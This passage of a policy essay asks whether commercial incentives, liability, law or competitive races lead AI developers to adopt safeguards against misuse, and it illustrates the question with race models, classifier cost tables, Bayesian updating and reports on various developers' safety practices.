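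*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a version of this mathematically. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost money, but a team that skips them may be found out and earn nothing from that round. To use invented numbers, suppose a round is worth 100, precautions cost 5, and skipping them makes a team one and a half times as fast. If both teams are careful, each earns 50 − 5 = 45. A team that skips precautions against a careful rival earns 60 if nobody finds out. Ignoring the risk of disaster, skipping them earns more on average if the chance of exposure is below 25 per cent, since 0.75 × 60 = 45.

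A developer's exposure depends on whether people can trace the harm to its product. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually identify a faulty product, and its maker suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause. Misuse of a downloaded model can be even harder to trace, though public reports linked the attack on South Korean banks to a DeepSeek model.

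Lawsuits also can't make a company pay more than it has. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed in January 2026. If a court held a company of that size responsible for an attack that did $100 billion of damage, the company could cover at most 7 per cent of it, and it would lose no more if the damage were ten times as large.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about incentives that law has shaped. They point to races to the bottom on safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, which happened because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They argue that the races ended once regulation made the companies bear it. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because regulators revoked its licence. The market rewarded safety there, but a regulator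 could also remove an unsafe company from it.

That argument is about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to be the main defence against misuse, because a model often has no information about what its output is for. A persuasive email could be marketing or a phishing attack. They would rely more on email filters, secure software and checks on people who order biological materials. They would therefore be less worried than Anthropic about weak safeguards at lagging developers.

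### Why misuse is a hard case

In an ordinary market, a company makes money by serving its customers well. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a baker who profits from making better bread, which also benefits the neighbourhood. But when a sale affects people who take no part in it, which economists call an externality, the company can profit without serving those people well. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack are in that position. They did not choose the model and can't punish its developer by buying a different one.

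In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei writes that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of its models. At 5 per cent, a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would spend $50 million of that on classifiers.

| | Per year |
|---|---|
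| Cost of the classifier | $50 million |
| Reduction in the chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage | 1 percentage point |
| Expected damage avoided | $1 billion |
| Share of the damage that would fall on the company | 2 per cent |
| Company's own expected saving | $20 million |

The classifier prevents damage worth twenty times its cost, but the company loses $30 million by installing it. The company would break even only if it bore 5 per cent of the damage.

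The company may also lose users whose legitimate requests it blocks, as when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model.

Amodei doesn't think the market will solve this problem. He says that the classifiers reduce Anthropic's profit margins and that the company uses them because it is the right thing to do. He worries about a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies save money by removing their classifiers, and concludes that no single company can prevent this by acting voluntarily. So a leading advocate of the race to the top rejects premise 2 for one of the most important misuse safeguards. According to Rogelberg (2025), he also said in a November 2025 television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions.

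### When rivals cut corners

Companies could match one another's cuts to safeguards, although optimists expect them to match the safeguards themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the standard model of such a race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI system, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. More safety slows progress, so a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

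*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a disaster that would hurt everyone won't make companies hold back, however large the disaster. A company that holds back will still suffer if a rival causes the disaster, so the loss cancels out when the company compares holding back with going ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint. In their model, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and risk begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, restraint is stable but racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

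Part of the result is a simple formula. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, *α* the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Starting level with safety research, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if the risk of disaster, *λ*, is high enough:

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

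With invented yearly values of *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.10 and *β* = 0.06, the minimum risk is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 per cent a year. The risk may have to be higher than that before firms hold back, because each could still gain by breaking away from a rival that does.

This kind of fear restrains firms less when the risk is misuse. The formula counts only disasters that end both firms' profits, and most attacks would leave the industry in business. If one attack in ten led governments to shut the industry down, attacks would have to occur at a rate of 20 per cent a year to have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest abilities, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

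*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could reduce the danger of a race between three AI companies. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. They finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but a common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is an illustration of a mechanism, not a forecast. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Gan also concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits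 but doesn't limit speed.

Gan models catastrophe as a loss of control. In his model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the safer pace. This result may not apply to misuse, because publishing everything would also give attackers the most capable models.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is very different from a company's release decision, but the result gives a reason to expect less caution from developers that are trying to catch up in ability.

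### What each view predicts

| If this is the main force | Who moves first | When | What changes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Companies that sell to businesses | When buyers compare models on safety | Safeguards in use and measured resistance, mainly against harm to the buyer |
| Reputation and liability | Well-known companies under criticism | After a scandal, attack or lawsuit | Promises and documents, and defences against traceable harm |
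| Law | Companies with legal duties | Around legal deadlines | Whatever the law requires, which so far is mostly documents |
| A race between rivals | Companies that are behind cut safeguards first | As competition tightens | Costly safeguards and promises to stop become weaker |

The customer explanation fits well with one finding, that lagging developers improved most at refusing openly malicious requests. A business worried about embarrassment would want those refusals. But they are the easiest safeguard to add, so they might have improved without pressure from customers. And if that pressure were making xAI's models safer, they should have become better at resisting planted instructions, which can make an agent harm the business that uses it. Instead, Grok 4.20 was much worse at this than Grok 4.

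Concern for reputation could explain xAI's model card for Grok 4 and DeepSeek's safety report on R1, which both followed specific criticism. It doesn't explain why Mistral and Z.ai still had no published safety framework more than a year after missing their deadline. Legal pressure fits xAI's revisions best, but Mistral had no published framework despite signing the whole European code, and Moonshot filtered its training data without a specific legal duty to do so.

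The race models correctly predict that leading developers would weaken their promises to pause, but not that the same companies would strengthen their biology filters or that xAI and several Chinese developers would add safeguards. The difference in cost may explain this. A developer that pauses can lose months of sales, while a filter may add only a few per cent to the cost of running a model. If so, competition is more likely to discourage developers from withholding a model than from using filters. That problem is most serious for open-weight models, which guardrails on a hosted service can't protect.

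### How much should the timing change anyone's mind?

Sceptics can point out that lagging developers adopted rules only after laws and incidents. Bayes' rule shows how far this should shift someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses:

- **Market:** customers and investors alone lead developers to add adequate safeguards.
- **Pressure:** developers also need a push from law, public criticism or incidents.

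Suppose someone starts out thinking that each is 50 per cent likely. If outside pressure is needed, adoption after laws and incidents is what one would expect, so give it a probability of 80 per cent. If the market suffices, late adoption is still fairly likely, because the models became dangerous at about the same time as the laws and incidents arrived, so give it 60 per cent. All these numbers are invented. The new belief in the pressure hypothesis is:

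(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 57 per cent

The belief rises by only seven points, because both hypotheses predicted much the same thing. What matters is the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Chance of late adoption if the market suffices | Chance if pressure is needed | Belief in pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

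The bottom row is for readers who think a working market would have produced safeguards by early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The argument then depends on when the market should have acted, and optimists had not named a date in advance.

Other evidence would separate the hypotheses better. If two developers had equally capable models and similar customers but only one had legal duties, a difference in their safeguards would be informative. So would evidence that a lagging developer built strong defences before any law, scandal or attack gave it a reason to.

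### Replies from both sides

Optimists can reply that the lagging developers behaved sensibly, because their models were weaker in early 2025 and safeguards on a harmless model waste money. Once open models became good at hacking, four Chinese developers restricted new models without a specific legal duty to, and one of them, MiniMax, held back abilities it could have sold.

This is a good answer to the charge that companies act only when the law forces them. It is less convincing as a defence of waiting, because a company can't recall weights it has already published. Some companies with dangerous models also failed to act, most clearly Z.ai. Those that did act may also have had motives other than profit, such as conscience or private pressure from officials.

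Sceptics can reply that much of the change was in written policies rather than in practice. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the safety frameworks they scored are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Without such a person, it's unclear who would argue for a safeguard when it threatens a product launch. The sceptics' best evidence, however, is that attackers could still get past the trained refusals of DeepSeek's model in late 2026.

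Anthropic's record doesn't fit either side's view well. In 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told TIME that voluntary commitments like Anthropic's could "easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". In February 2026 the company weakened its promise to pause. Dario Amodei said that month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Fortune, 2026). Yet the company kept its classifiers, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models. This restraint shows that a company can put safety ahead of sales, at least for a time, but it isn't evidence that the market rewards safety if it loses the company money.

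### One weak developer is enough

Even if commercial incentives lead most developers to adopt strong safeguards, a determined attacker needs only one developer that lacks them. Suppose nine developers make equally capable models, and incentives give each a 90 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. If the chances are independent, the probability that all nine have them is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 91 per cent. Real developers copy one another and face similar pressures, so their chances are not independent. The probability that all nine have strong safeguards would therefore be higher, but it could still be far too low when the possible harm is a biological attack.

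The argument also affects how companies reason about their own conduct. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* explains that people see less point in restraint if they expect others to cause the same harm anyway. DeepSeek and OpenAI have put this reasoning into written rules, DeepSeek in its release levels and OpenAI in its clause on competitors.

There are limits to the argument. Less determined attackers may not compare models, so safeguards at popular companies still prevent some harm. The least protected model may also be less capable, as GLM-5.2 was at building exploits. But this advantage doesn't last, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

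The same problem weakens national laws. A rule in California or Brussels can improve the companies it covers, but an attacker can download a model from a company it doesn't cover. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want governments to spend more on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks wherever they come from. Hospitals and power companies would get help to find and fix flaws in their software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience.

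Resilience doesn't remove the incentive problem, because someone still has to pay to protect strangers. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. No US federal law required them to screen the order.
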